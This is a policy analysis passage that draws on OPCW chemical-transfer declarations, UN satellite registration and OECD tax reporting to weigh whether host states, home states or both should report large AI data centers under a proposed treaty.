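The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists mostly mundane causes for discrepancies. Officials mistype a number, or enter liters where the form asks for kilograms. One country reads "1,500 tonnes" as fifteen hundred tonnes and another as one and a half. An official may also name the wrong chemical, which can produce two mismatches. Customs codes can contribute to this error because one code may cover several chemicals, although the guidance doesn't list codes as a separate cause.

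Two states' declarations of mixtures can differ even when neither makes a mistake. The Convention requires no declaration for a mixture containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or of most Schedule 2 chemicals, but a state may choose a stricter limit. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter counts mixtures above 10 percent and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importer uses the 30 percent limit and declares 21 tonnes. The declarations differ by 4.8 tonnes, and neither state has to correct its own.

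Weight thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose three companies each export 0.8 tonnes of a chemical with a 1-tonne threshold, all to one buyer abroad. If the exporting government asks only companies above 1 tonne to report, it receives no reports, while the importing government receives a report of 2.4 tonnes. Both governments used the same threshold, but the exporting government applied it to each company, whereas under the Convention it applies to the national total. Britain avoids this problem by setting no minimum for declarations of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, though its figures may still differ from those of a trading partner that sets one.

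Shipping routes add to the confusion. An exporter may declare the country a cargo passed through instead of its destination. A government may also fail to declare shipments through a free port or free trade zone on its territory because it doesn't know about them.

Dates can produce a mismatch even if both governments keep perfect records. Suppose state A ships 100 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical on 20 December 2025, and it arrives in state B on 10 January 2026. A counts the shipment when it leaves and B when it arrives. With no other trade between them, their declarations would look like this:

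| Year | A's exports to B | B's imports from A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 tonnes | 0 | 100 tonnes |
| 2026 | 0 | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Both years | 100 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 0 |

One honestly reported shipment has produced two mismatches, each more than three times the threshold. If A sent another 100 tonnes every December, the yearly totals would match from 2026 on, although the two governments would be counting different shipments. Data centers could raise the same problem if the host reported chips when they arrived and the home state reported them when the company switched them on.

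### What the OPCW does about a mismatch

The Secretariat writes to the states concerned, and each checks its records and returns a form giving the cause of the mismatch. If a state finds a typing error, the Secretariat treats the form as an amendment to its declaration. If the cause is a year-end shipment, both declarations stand and the Secretariat subtracts the amount shipped from each year's mismatch. In the example above, it would subtract 100 tonnes from each year, leaving no mismatch.

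A state can also answer "not identified", which means it has checked its figures and stands by them. If both states give this answer, the mismatch remains. They can consult each other, but the guidance doesn't describe how the OPCW would settle a lasting disagreement. The OPCW's report on 2024 doesn't give the number of mismatches that governments resolved.

The OPCW has also tried to prevent mismatches. According to the WTO, OPCW member states have adopted common guidelines on reporting imports and exports, partly for this purpose. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) added advice on resolving mismatches. In November 2024, officials from 128 member states met in The Hague and discussed best practices, according to a separate OPCW (2025) note on training. Because the rate of mismatches has been so steady, guidance alone seems unlikely to solve the problem while states can still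 use different thresholds and dates.

### Trade with states outside the Convention

A nonparty files no declarations, so the OPCW has no figures from it to compare with those of its trading partners. The Convention deals with this by restricting the parties' own trade. Since April 2000, parties have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another.

They may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a nonparty, but only after its government supplies an *end-use certificate*. The certificate must state:

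- that the buyer will use the chemicals only for purposes the Convention allows
- that nobody will transfer them to another country
- the types and quantities
- what the chemicals are for, and the names and addresses of the end users

This trade still takes place. Seven parties declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three nonparties in 2023.

It's difficult to tell how much these rules have encouraged states to join. At the end of 2024 the convention had 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not among them. But states had other reasons to join. Syria did so in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. The best evidence that the rules had an effect may come from the United States, where the chemical industry supported ratification in 1997 partly because it feared losing exports. This suggests that the restrictions can create a domestic lobby for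 joining, but not that they decided the outcome.

The ban also covers only a small part of the trade. In 2023, parties reported transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals, the banned category, and about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. Schedule 2 chemicals were less than 2 percent of the total by weight, though their share by value may have been larger. A ban on selling advanced AI chips to nonparties would probably put far more pressure on a host, because a data center can't easily replace those chips.

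The MIRI draft treaty's presumption against chip sales to nonparties resembles the Schedule 2 rule, but the certificate seems more useful for advance notice. If the United States had joined an AI agreement and Malaysia had not, Washington could require a certificate from the Malaysian government before chips left for Johor, stating their quantity, the building that would house them and the company that would run them. Malaysia would then provide most of the information in a notice without becoming a party. But it would need to know the end user to sign truthfully, and its rules don't currently require data centers to disclose that. A promise not to transfer the chips also wouldn't stop a foreign customer from renting them remotely.

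### What the second report is worth

A state can learn from an exporter's declaration about a shipment it missed in its own free port. Similarly, a home state's report could help a host find out about a tenant it didn't know it had.

Having two states report the same thing produces many false alarms. Each of the 567 mismatches involves two governments, so checking them all could mean up to 1,134 reviews in a year, and officials would have to go back to companies for some of them. Britain's authority already contacts about 350 organizations a year to collect information for its chemical declarations, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Late filing adds to the work, because the Secretariat can't compare two declarations until it has both. Only 76 of the 102 states that declared their 2023 activities met the deadline.

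False alarms also weaken the cross-check. If one of the 567 mismatches concealed a diversion to a weapons program, it would look much like the other 566. A government hiding a diversion could blame the mismatch on a year-end shipment and expect the Secretariat to find that plausible.

The record for Schedule 1 chemicals is much better. Both states must normally notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each transfer, so this is also a case of advance notice. Parties declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both states had notified and declared 28 of them. Only the receiving state had reported the other one. These numbers can't prove that separate notices work better than yearly totals, because there are few such transfers and officials have strong reasons to be careful with nerve agents. But a notice about one shipment is much easier to match than a total that combines many.

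Large data centers resemble Schedule 1 transfers in that they are relatively few and each has an address. If Malaysia and the home states both reported the 117 approved projects, and their reports disagreed as often as those on the larger chemical transfers, there would be about 82 mismatches to investigate in one country. Malaysia and each home state could avoid many of them by filing a separate notice for each site, with a shared project number and the same definition of capacity. Reporting yearly chip totals by country would probably recreate most of the problems with Schedules 2 and 3.

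## Satellites and company tax reports: choosing one state to report

When two states report the same chemical shipment, their figures often disagree, and officials in both have to find out why. Satellites and multinational companies' tax reports involve less of this work because normally only one state reports, even if several could. Under the Registration Convention, a 1975 UN treaty, the states involved in a launch decide together which of them will report. For tax reports, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, set a fixed order of priority among states in 2015. Neither system gives advance notice, since states register satellites after launch and companies file after the tax year ends. But an agreement on data centers would also have to choose among several states that could report.

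### Four ways to be a launching state

The Convention requires a *launching state* to enter each satellite in a national registry and send the details to the UN. In the United Nations (1979) text of the treaty, a state can qualify in four ways:

- It launches the object.
- It procures the launch, for example by ordering it from someone else.
- The launch takes place from its territory.
- The launch takes place from its facility.

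One satellite can have three launching states. If a Japanese agency ordered a launch on an American rocket from a pad in New Zealand, all three countries would probably qualify. Article II of the United Nations treaty then requires them to "jointly determine which one of them shall register the object". It sets no deadline for the choice and names no state to register the object if they can't agree.

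The Convention also doesn't specify which state should contact the others first. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), adopted in December 2007, assign that task to the state whose territory or facility was used for the launch. It should contact the other states that might qualify, unless they already have an agreement. In a joint launch, the state responsible for operating each object should register it. Governments should also encourage launch companies to tell their customers to approach the right state about registration. The recommendations aren't binding, and the resolution neither amends the Convention nor interprets it authoritatively.

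Under the recommendations, Malaysia would contact the home states of a Johor data center's owner, operator and tenant, and one of the four states would then report the data center. To do this, Malaysia would have to know who the tenant was.

### How governments choose

The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which keeps the international register, collected questionnaires and interviews from 46 states and the European Space Agency for *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023). The answers are anonymous, so readers can't check them against each state's filings, but anonymity may have made officials franker.

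Ownership and effective control of the satellite were among the most common tests. Some governments asked who had their "hands on the joystick". One had changed its law to test for legal authority over the company steering the satellite instead. Data centers raise the same question when a local subsidiary runs the chips on orders from a parent company abroad.

Several states that host launches said they try to persuade the customer's state to register the satellite. Some won't authorize a launch until the two governments have agreed on this, and some launch companies require it too. Other host states have standing agreements with another country that cover all launches involving the two. In extreme cases, a host has reluctantly registered a foreign satellite itself to avoid leaving an "orphan satellite" that no state had registered.

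Hosts are reluctant to register a satellite partly because they worry about liability. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state of registry also keeps jurisdiction and control over the satellite, so its officials have continuing work to do.

Translation can also cause problems. Officials from Spanish-speaking countries told UNOOSA that the Spanish text translates "procures" with a verb meaning "promotes". A government that encouraged a launch without ordering it might therefore count as a launching state under the Spanish text but not the English one. Terms such as "operates" and "controls" could cause similar problems in an AI treaty.

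### An American satellite launched from New Zealand

On 18 February 2025, Rocket Lab launched the American company BlackSky's satellite Global-31 from New Zealand. According to the *About us* page of New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, Rocket Lab is a US corporation with a subsidiary in New Zealand. The United States was therefore connected to the launch through both the customer and the rocket company, and New Zealand through its territory.

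The United Nations published New Zealand's filing for that quarter and the American filing for February under the same title, *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025).

| Object | New Zealand's filing | US filing |
|---|---|---|
| Global-31 | Listed as not registered by New Zealand | Registered |
| Rocket's kick stage, which takes the satellite to its final orbit | Registered | Not listed |
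| Main rocket body | Registered | Not listed |

Between them, the two governments registered each of the three objects once. New Zealand also named BlackSky as the satellite's owner or operator and the United States as another launching state. New Zealand's data entered the UN register on 10 June, almost eight weeks before the American data on 4 August. If the United States had forgotten to register the satellite, UNOOSA would have known which government to ask. A host that isn't responsible for reporting a data center could similarly send a short notice that the site exists and that it expects another state to report it.

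Both filings list Global-31 under the same international designator, 2025-033B. This shows that they describe the same satellite, even though one puts the lowest point of its orbit at 455 kilometers and the other at 460. A shared project number could likewise show that two notices describe the same data center.

New Zealand could name the owner because its law requires the information before launch. The *Outer Space and High-altitude Activities Act 2017* requires a launch company to have a license, make sure that someone holds a permit for each payload, and give the government the date, location and intended path of the launch.

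The two countries don't divide registration by ownership. New Zealand registered the rocket parts even though it listed Rocket Lab's American company as their owner or operator. It did the same in filings under that title for April to June 2024, October to December 2024 and July to September 2025. Across the four filings, New Zealand registered 29 rocket parts and listed 35 payloads from six other countries as not on its registry. The last filing also reports a University of Auckland satellite launched from California, so New Zealand seems to accept the same rule when it is the home state.

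Even this careful system can leave objects out. New Zealand's filing for early 2025 includes two rocket parts from a launch on 26 March but none of the satellites. The gap in the designators suggests there were eight satellites, and New Zealand may have reported them later. The filings also come too late to serve as a warning. The main rocket body from the Global-31 launch fell out of orbit on 26 February, two and a half months before New Zealand sent its note.

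### A satellite sold in orbit

The Convention works less well when a company acquires a satellite after launch. In 1998, Intelsat, then an intergovernmental organization with 143 member countries, created New Skies Satellites, a company headquartered in The Hague. Intelsat transferred five working satellites and a sixth still under construction to the new company, according to SpaceDaily.

New Skies later received two more satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, which others had launched and positioned in 2002. UNOOSA's online index showed both as unregistered and marked them "for Netherlands". The Dutch government objected in the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003 from the Permanent Mission* (2003). It argued that nobody under Dutch jurisdiction or control had launched or positioned the satellites, so the Netherlands was not a launching state and had no duty to register them.

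The Netherlands accepted international responsibility for operating the satellites and claimed jurisdiction and control over them. It supervised the operator but did not consider itself one of the states that could register the satellites. The launching states still had that duty, but they had little reason to follow what a Dutch company did with the satellites afterward.

The Dutch reading is reasonable, but others are possible. If New Skies ordered a satellite for delivery in orbit, it arguably procured the launch, since the seller could not have delivered the satellite without one. Whether the Netherlands also procured the launch depends on whether a private company's order counts as the state's. The Convention's definition doesn't mention private companies, and several governments told UNOOSA they had widened their own definitions to cover them.

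That argument would not work for INTELSAT 513, which was launched in 1988, ten years before New Skies existed. In the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 18 February 2004 from the Permanent Mission* (2004), the Netherlands reported that the satellite had left its working orbit but again denied being a launching state. It asked the UN to display the information the way the index marks unofficial data. Almost 16 years after launch, the index still showed the satellite as unregistered. By 2009, judging by the title of the United Nations' *Renseignements fournis conformément au Traité sur les principes régissant les activités* (2009), the Netherlands was sending information under the Outer Space Treaty instead.

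The General Assembly's 2007 recommendations partly deal with such sales. After a change of supervision, the state of registry could tell the UN the date of the change, the new owner or operator, and any change in the satellite's position or function. If no state had registered the satellite, the state now responsible for it could send this information. In both cases the resolution uses "could", which is weaker than the "should" it uses for contacting other launching states.

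The United States is more flexible than the Netherlands was. In its February 2025 filing, it says that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for every object it registers, and that it registers them to make the treaties work in practice. Some governments told UNOOSA that their law would not let them register objects for which they are not a launching State. If an American company had bought NSS-7, the satellite might well have appeared in the register.

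The Dutch case shows the risk of tying the duty to report a data center to the states involved in building it. If a Singaporean company bought a finished campus in Johor, Singapore could give the same answer as the Netherlands. An AI agreement should therefore base the duty on who owns or operates the site now.

### How complete the register is

States have registered about 85 percent of the satellites, probes, crewed spacecraft and similar objects ever launched, according to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (with a list dated 23 February 2026). Payload's *International Partnerships Complicate Space Registry, State Says* reported an earlier UN figure of 88 percent. Slides for UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) gave a figure of about 91.5 percent for September 2025, or 19,928 of roughly 21,750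 functional objects. The registered share may not have fallen, because the three figures may not count the same things.

Late filing probably explains much of the gap. A record 4,434 satellites went into orbit in 2025, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026). Governments registered only 2,636 that year, according to UNOOSA highlights reposted on Gondola. Global-31 took 167 days to be registered, in a filing that also covers a month of Starlink satellites. If every satellite took that long, about 2,000 would be unregistered at any time (4,434 × 167 ÷ 365), even if every government eventually filed. That could be more than half of the missing 15 percent.

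The Convention requires states to send the information "as soon as practicable". Governments told UNOOSA that in practice this can mean anything from days to years. With a fixed deadline, it would at least be clear which notices were late, and an agreement on advance notice would almost certainly need one.

Other satellites may never enter the register. Governments gave UNOOSA several reasons for not registering an object:

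- They had not joined the Convention.
- Students had built the satellite for education or demonstration.
- The satellite had already fallen back to Earth.
- They expected another state to register it.
- They were not a launching state.
- The operator had not yet supplied the facts.

The fourth reason is the missing notification that joint choice is supposed to prevent. The study doesn't report how often this happens, so it can't show how often joint choice fails. Lala (2008), in *Registration of geostationary satellites by the United Nations*, found that about 15 percent of the geostationary satellites launched by the end of 2007 were unregistered, and that most of these belonged to nonparties or commercial operators. Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator and are fairly easy to identify, yet some still went unregistered, so knowing that an object exists doesn't ensure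 that a state will register it.

Since 1961, a General Assembly resolution has let any UN member register satellites voluntarily, even if it has not joined the Convention. Malaysia, a nonparty, used the resolution for its latest registration, according to the UNOOSA study. But UNOOSA found that some nonparties refuse to register because they have no duty to.

### Company tax reports and the fixed order

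A tax official in Malaysia can normally see the accounts of a foreign group's Malaysian subsidiary, but not those of its sister companies abroad. The official therefore might not know if the group records large profits in a country where it has few staff. Under the OECD's 2015 standard, large groups prepare a *country-by-country report*, which gives their revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets in each country. It also lists the companies in the group and what they do.

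The procedure has seven steps:

1. The group checks its size. It has to report if its combined revenue in the previous year was at least €750 million, or roughly the equivalent in local currency.
2. It identifies its ultimate parent, which prepares accounts for the whole group.
3. Each subsidiary tells its own tax authority which company will file the report and in which country. The standard sets the end of the tax year as the deadline, though some countries allow longer.
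4. The ultimate parent files one report with its home tax authority within 12 months of the end of the year.
5. The home authority sends the report to the other countries where the group operates, normally within 15 months of the end of the year. Each pair of countries needs an exchange arrangement.
6. If this route fails for one of three reasons, a host may require the local subsidiary to file the report.
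7. The group can avoid those local demands by choosing a substitute parent, another company in the group that files for all of it. Its country must require such reports and exchange them with the host.

For the calendar year 2025, each host would normally learn by 31 December 2025 which company was filing. The parent would file by 31 December 2026, and the hosts would receive the report by 31 March 2027. Data centers would need a much faster timetable, but the early notice in step 3 is worth copying because a host that knows which company will file also knows whom to ask if nothing arrives.

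The standard allows a host to demand the report locally under any of three conditions:

- The parent's country doesn't require the parent to file.
- The two countries have a tax agreement that permits automatic exchange, but no arrangement for exchanging these reports is in effect by the filing deadline.
- The parent's country has suspended the exchange improperly or persistently failed to send reports, and the host has told the local subsidiary so.

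A host with no suitable tax agreement can't use the second condition. If the parent's country requires the report but has no legal way to send it, that host may receive nothing. The standard allows this gap because its purpose is to encourage governments to exchange reports and to limit local demands on companies.

The substitute parent matters most for groups with many subsidiaries. For example, a group might have its parent in a country with no reporting law and subsidiaries in Malaysia, France and Japan. All three hosts could demand the same report. If the French subsidiary became the substitute parent, it could file once in France, and the French authorities would send the report to Malaysia and Japan. A host that had no exchange arrangement with France could still demand its own copy.

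### How well the tax system works

The OECD estimated in 2015 that the €750 million threshold would exempt 85 to 90 percent of multinational groups but cover about 90 percent of corporate revenue. More than 100 countries and territories have since adopted reporting laws, and OECD peer reviews have found that nearly every group above the threshold now has to file. This is good evidence that governments can agree on a fixed order, but weaker evidence that every group files accurately, because the reviews mainly examine laws and exchange procedures, not individual reports.

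The OECD recommended that reporting begin with tax years starting in January 2016, but the American requirement applied only to years starting on or after 30 June. American groups that used the calendar year could therefore have faced demands from many host states for their 2016 reports. The US tax authority let parent companies file voluntarily for that period, and OECD guidance allowed hosts to accept those reports in place of local ones. The prospect of filing in many host states gave companies a reason to report at home before the law required it.

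Some host countries still receive little information from company tax reports. To get reports from abroad, a country must keep them confidential, use them appropriately and have its own reporting law. Many lower-income countries have struggled to meet these conditions. A data center agreement with similar conditions could leave a host without information about its own sites, so the agreement should probably let the host see any notice about them.

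Choosing one state to report also doesn't guarantee correct figures. In the early company tax reports, some groups included dividends from their own subsidiaries in profit, so the same earnings could be counted twice in one report. A home state could likewise count chips twice if an operator and a tenant in the same group both listed them.

### Flexibility or certainty

When governments choose the reporting state together, they can pick the one that suits each project. New Zealand and the United States could divide the three objects from one launch, whereas a rule based on the operator's nationality might have assigned them all to the United States. For a data center with a Malaysian owner, an Australian operator and an American tenant, the governments could choose whichever state had the best information. They could also choose the host if the operator's state had not joined the agreement.

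The drawback is that governments have to negotiate. Separate talks about each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects would take a great deal of time, though standing agreements with its main partners would make most of these talks unnecessary. Agreement would be harder to reach between governments on bad terms. If a Chinese company rented American-owned computing power in Johor, Washington and Beijing might each have reasons not to discuss it, and construction would continue in the meantime.

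With a fixed order, states don't have to discuss each project. Failures to report are also easier to identify, because everyone knows which state should have reported and when the next one may act. But the fixed order for tax reports depends on an existing definition, since accounting rules usually make clear which company prepares the group's accounts. No equally settled rule identifies the responsible company when different groups own, operate and rent a data center, so drafters would have to write one before a fixed order could give the same certainty.

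The two methods can also be combined. An agreement could give the states a few weeks after the host issued a building permit to choose which of them would report the data center. If they missed the deadline, the duty would go to the first state in a fixed order. The states could still choose a different reporter for an unusual project, but the data center would have a reporter even if negotiations failed.

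Drafters would then have to decide which state comes first. In both systems it is usually the home state, with the host as a fallback. This makes sense for a satellite, which leaves the host within minutes, and for a tax report, which covers a whole group. A data center stays in the host state, which usually hears about the project first, so there is a good case for putting the host first.

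## The allocation rules tested on one campus

The precedents follow different allocation rules. The home state usually reports satellites and company taxes, the host does most nuclear reporting, and both states report chemical shipments. Real data centers differ in too many ways to compare easily, so this section uses an invented campus and changes one fact at a time.

The campus will draw 500 megawatts. A company from the host state owns the site. A company from state A operates the computers, which use 400 of the 500 megawatts. A company from state B rents a quarter of that computing load, or 100 megawatts. The number of notices depends on several assumptions:

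- Every party complies, and on time.
- The home state is where the operator's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is state A.
- State B has no duty, because its company is only a tenant.
- The fixed order puts the host first and state A second.
- Under joint choice, the host and state A always reach agreement. If only one of them is a party, it gives notice alone.

| Rule | Host and A are parties | Only the host is | Only A is | Neither is |
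|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Home only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both states | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Joint choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Fixed order and joint choice do best here, since each produces one notice whenever at least one of the two states has joined. The result for joint choice depends partly on the assumption that the states always agree. Satellites have gone unregistered when each state expected another to act, and this campus could go without notice for the same reason.

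The value of a second reporter depends on which states join the treaty. Suppose there are 100 such campuses, each with a different host and home state, and 70 percent of hosts and 70 percent of home states join, independently of each other. Both states would be parties for 49 campuses, only one for 42, and neither for 9. A host-only or home-only rule would miss 30 campuses, while the other three rules would miss 9. But allies tend to join treaties together. If every host made the same choice as its home state, all five rules would miss 30.

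The both-states rule looks better if states do not always comply. If both states were parties for all 100 campuses and each failed to report one in ten, a host-only rule would miss 10 campuses. If both states had to report and their failures were independent, only 1 campus would go unreported, but 81 would be reported twice. A fixed order could miss as few without the duplicates, provided state A learned of the host's failure in time to report the campus itself. None of these rules helps when both states want secrecy, as Syria and North Korea apparently did.

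### How 500 megawatts becomes 900

Under the both-states rule, the host might report 500 megawatts, the power the site can draw from the grid. State A might report 400 megawatts, the load of the computers. Both figures would be correct, since the other 100 megawatts go to cooling, lighting and other equipment. But a government that mistook the two reports for two campuses would count 900 megawatts, 80 percent too many. If state B also reported its company's 100 megawatts, the total would be 1,000, twice the real figure.

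The error grows if someone uses the total to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI's record of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, lists a computing load of 824 megawatts and chips equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s. At the same ratio, the invented campus would hold the equivalent of about 494,000 H100s. A government that treated all 900 megawatts as computing load would estimate 1.1 million.

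A shared facility number solves most of the problem, because it shows that the two notices describe the same campus. The host could issue the number with the first building permit, or the agreement's secretariat could issue it if the host hasn't joined. Baker and colleagues distinguish a data center from the clusters of connected servers inside it. The number should belong to the data center, because the building stays in place when an operator replaces or moves a cluster.

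Coordinates help when someone leaves out the number or mistypes it. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and are close together, which as a rule of thumb means less than 10 kilometers apart. While looking for a Meta data center in a business park, Epoch also found Amazon and Microsoft sites there, so a government that merged notices by location alone might record three campuses as one.

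With a shared number and coordinates, other governments would know there was one campus but might not know whether its capacity was 400 or 500 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts computing load to site power by multiplying it by an overhead ratio, normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. The invented campus has a ratio of 1.25 (500 ÷ 400). If the secretariat divided the host's 500 megawatts by 1.4, it would get a computing load of 357 megawatts and suspect state A of overreporting by 43 megawatts.

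It would be simpler for both states to report computing load and give site power in a separate field. Epoch's records already separate the two. One entry for Abilene lists 206 megawatts of computing load and 288 of total power. Both notices for the invented campus would then list 400 megawatts under the same number, and other governments would count the 400 once. State B's 100 megawatts would appear as part of the 400.

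Outside observers couldn't easily correct a mistake about units. Epoch estimates that its figure for a site's computing load is within a factor of 1.4 of the true one 80 percent of the time. For this campus, the range is about 286 to 560 megawatts, which includes both 400 and 500.

### Four harder variants

Each variant below starts with the host and state A as parties and changes one fact.

| Rule | The owner sells to a company from a nonparty | The operator's headquarters moves to a nonparty | Companies from A and another party, C, each own half of the operator | The host doesn't know the tenant |
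|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Home only | 1 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Both states | 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Fixed order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Selling the site during construction doesn't change the number of notices under any rule, because the operator determines the home state. If the owner determined it, the sale would reduce the number of notices under the home-only rule from one to none. Even when the same state remains responsible, its notice names the wrong owner after the sale.

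A data center campus in Narvik, Norway, changed ownership before it was finished. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a 230-megawatt project that Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, expected to own equally. In March 2026 Aker exchanged its half for more shares in Nscale, which became the sole owner (Aker, 2026). Aker announced on 27 March that the transfer was complete. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reported in September that the builders of three of the campus's buildings did not expect to finish until 2027.

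The intended tenant also changed when Microsoft agreed to rent capacity at Narvik originally meant for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Nscale also formed a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. A notice based on the original announcement would have named the right town but the wrong owner and main customer. Norway would have been the host throughout, so its government could have sent every correction under a host-only rule.

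When the operator's headquarters moves to a nonparty, the home-only rule fails, although nothing has changed at the campus. State A also loses its claim to question the company as one of its nationals. It could make companies promise to keep reporting for a few years after they leave, but this would be hard to enforce against a company with no assets left there. The better safeguard is for state A to give a final notice naming the new home state, after which the host takes over giving notice.

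DayOne, the Singapore-based developer with sites in Johor, was once the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS and became independent in 2025, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). Under an ultimate-parent test, its home state would have changed from China to Singapore while its data centers stayed where they were.

It is hard to identify the home state of a joint venture without a majority owner because the venture may have no ultimate parent. Neither state A nor state C is the home state if the agreement requires a majority shareholder, but both are if any large shareholder is enough. When no shareholder has a majority, the agreement could treat the state where the joint venture has its own headquarters as the only home state.

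Defining the home state by the largest shareholder would be less stable. GDS now holds 19.4 percent of DayOne, while the investment firm Coatue and entities linked to Hillhouse, another investment firm, hold about 19.5 percent each (杨, 2026, *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*). A trade of a fraction of a percent could change DayOne's home state under that test, and the company was preparing to sell shares in New York. At Narvik, the same test would make Norway the home state, because Aker is Nscale's largest shareholder with 27.3 percent, while a headquarters test would make it Britain.

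If the host doesn't know about state B's company, the number of notices stays the same, but the host's notice can't name that company as the tenant. State A can get the name from the operator, so a both-states rule helps even though the host has already given notice. Under the other rules, state A would need a duty to send the host the missing facts.

Tenants are often hard to identify. Epoch AI lists a chip owner for 86 of the 96 sites in its database but a user for only 71. DayOne's share-sale filing doesn't name the customer that supplied nearly 70 percent of its revenue, and only press reports identified that customer as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. At Narvik, even an accurate list of tenants might include Microsoft but not OpenAI, which plans to get computing power there through Microsoft, according to Quartz (2026).

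A notice should let a state mark the tenant as unknown, so that other states don't read a blank as "no tenant". It could also label a name as confident, likely or speculative, as Epoch does.

### The case for the host

The best argument for making the host give notice is that the campus can't leave. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note for investors, warns that a host government has more practical leverage once a company has paid for land, buildings and a grid connection. That leverage is useful for notice because the host can demand a correction for as long as the campus needs permits and power, even if its owner or operator changes.

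A serious objection to having the host give notice is that it may lack the administrative capacity. Permits may be spread across national, provincial and municipal offices, and Quinn Emanuel notes that separate companies may hold the land, the project, the operation and the equipment. A host might have the names of all four companies and still not know who controls the chips.

But the number of notices should be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. A host with a tenth of the higher figure would have about 130 sites, and many of those wouldn't be AI data centers. The host government could make a completed form a condition of the building permit and leave the research to the developer. This answers the objection fairly well for the owner and operator, but less well for tenants who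 arrive after the permit.

Hosts need to take more care with existing sites, because foreign investors can sometimes claim compensation under investment treaties when a host changes its rules. The law firm Quinn Emanuel regards retroactive or discriminatory measures as riskier. A modest reporting duty should be fairly safe if it applies equally to domestic and foreign companies, but a duty aimed only at foreign owners would be easier to challenge.

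Companies could also avoid a host-only rule by building in nonparty states. They can do this only before construction, and it would usually save them very little. Delay is so expensive that few companies would accept a slower location just to avoid notice. The incentive would be much stronger if notice led to limits on what the campus could do, or if the company had something to hide.

### The case for the home state

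A home state can ask one parent company about all its data centers, including those in countries that never join the agreement. Of the investment in Richardson and colleagues' data with an identified American or Chinese operator, US companies accounted for 100% in 26 countries and Chinese companies for 100% in 8. The operator also knows more than the host state about the chips and customers.

Host governments might object on grounds of sovereignty. Many want data centers in their own countries partly to reduce their dependence on others. They may not welcome a notice from state A that gives the location of a campus on their territory to governments they distrust, especially if they learn of the notice only after it is sent. A host might also see the notice as a step toward a broader American or Chinese claim to regulate the site.

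State A can reply that it is only reporting its own company's activities and doesn't need to send officials to the host's territory. The agreement could state that a notice implies no claim to authority over the site, and could give the host a week to correct each draft notice. These terms should satisfy most hosts of ordinary commercial campuses, but not a host that keeps military data in the same building. Such a host might forbid the operator to tell its home government anything.

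A home-only rule would also burden states very unequally. US companies operate far more data center capacity abroad than Chinese companies seem to, so the United States would do most of the reporting and give China much more information than it got back. That may be fair, since the states whose companies control the most computing power have the most to report, but the US Senate is unlikely to accept that argument.

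Even the United States might struggle to check the notices. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. They doubt that the administration's $450 million request for 2027 would be enough. BIS could probably manage a basic duty to give notice, because passing on companies' reports takes far fewer people than verifying them. Confirming that companies had reported every foreign site would be much harder.

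### The case for both states

If both states report, a facility remains visible even if one government makes a mistake, and each can supply facts that the other lacks. Evasion is also harder, because a company could avoid all notice only if neither the host nor its home state were a party. A fixed order makes evasion equally hard, but it doesn't give other governments a second account to compare with the first.

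Companies would worry about their business secrets because two governments would hold each notice, and either might leak it or use it to help a domestic rival. AI companies often keep secret which data centers they use, and DayOne withheld its main customer's name even when asking the public to invest.

The two states could limit the damage by reporting different things. The host could report the address, site power and opening date, while state A reported the operator, the chips and the computing load. For the tenant, state A could report "100 megawatts, state B" without naming the company. But if state B had only one AI company large enough to rent that much, that entry would still identify it.

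Dividing the facts this way would also weaken the cross-check, since two notices with nothing in common can't be checked against each other. The host should therefore also report the computing load, along with the facility number. One overlapping figure would still expose a large omission, and judging by the trouble chemical exporters and importers have matching their annual totals, it would create far fewer mismatches than two complete reports.

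### When neither state has joined

None of the five rules produces a notice if neither the host nor state A is a party. If state B had joined, adding it to the end of the fixed order would help, but its company may know only about the 100 megawatts it rents. For information about the rest of the campus, other governments would have to rely on chip suppliers, contracts and their own observation.

| Fact | Chip-supplier conditions | Hosting contracts | Outside observation |
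|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes, if the supplier requires it | Yes | Usually, for large sites |
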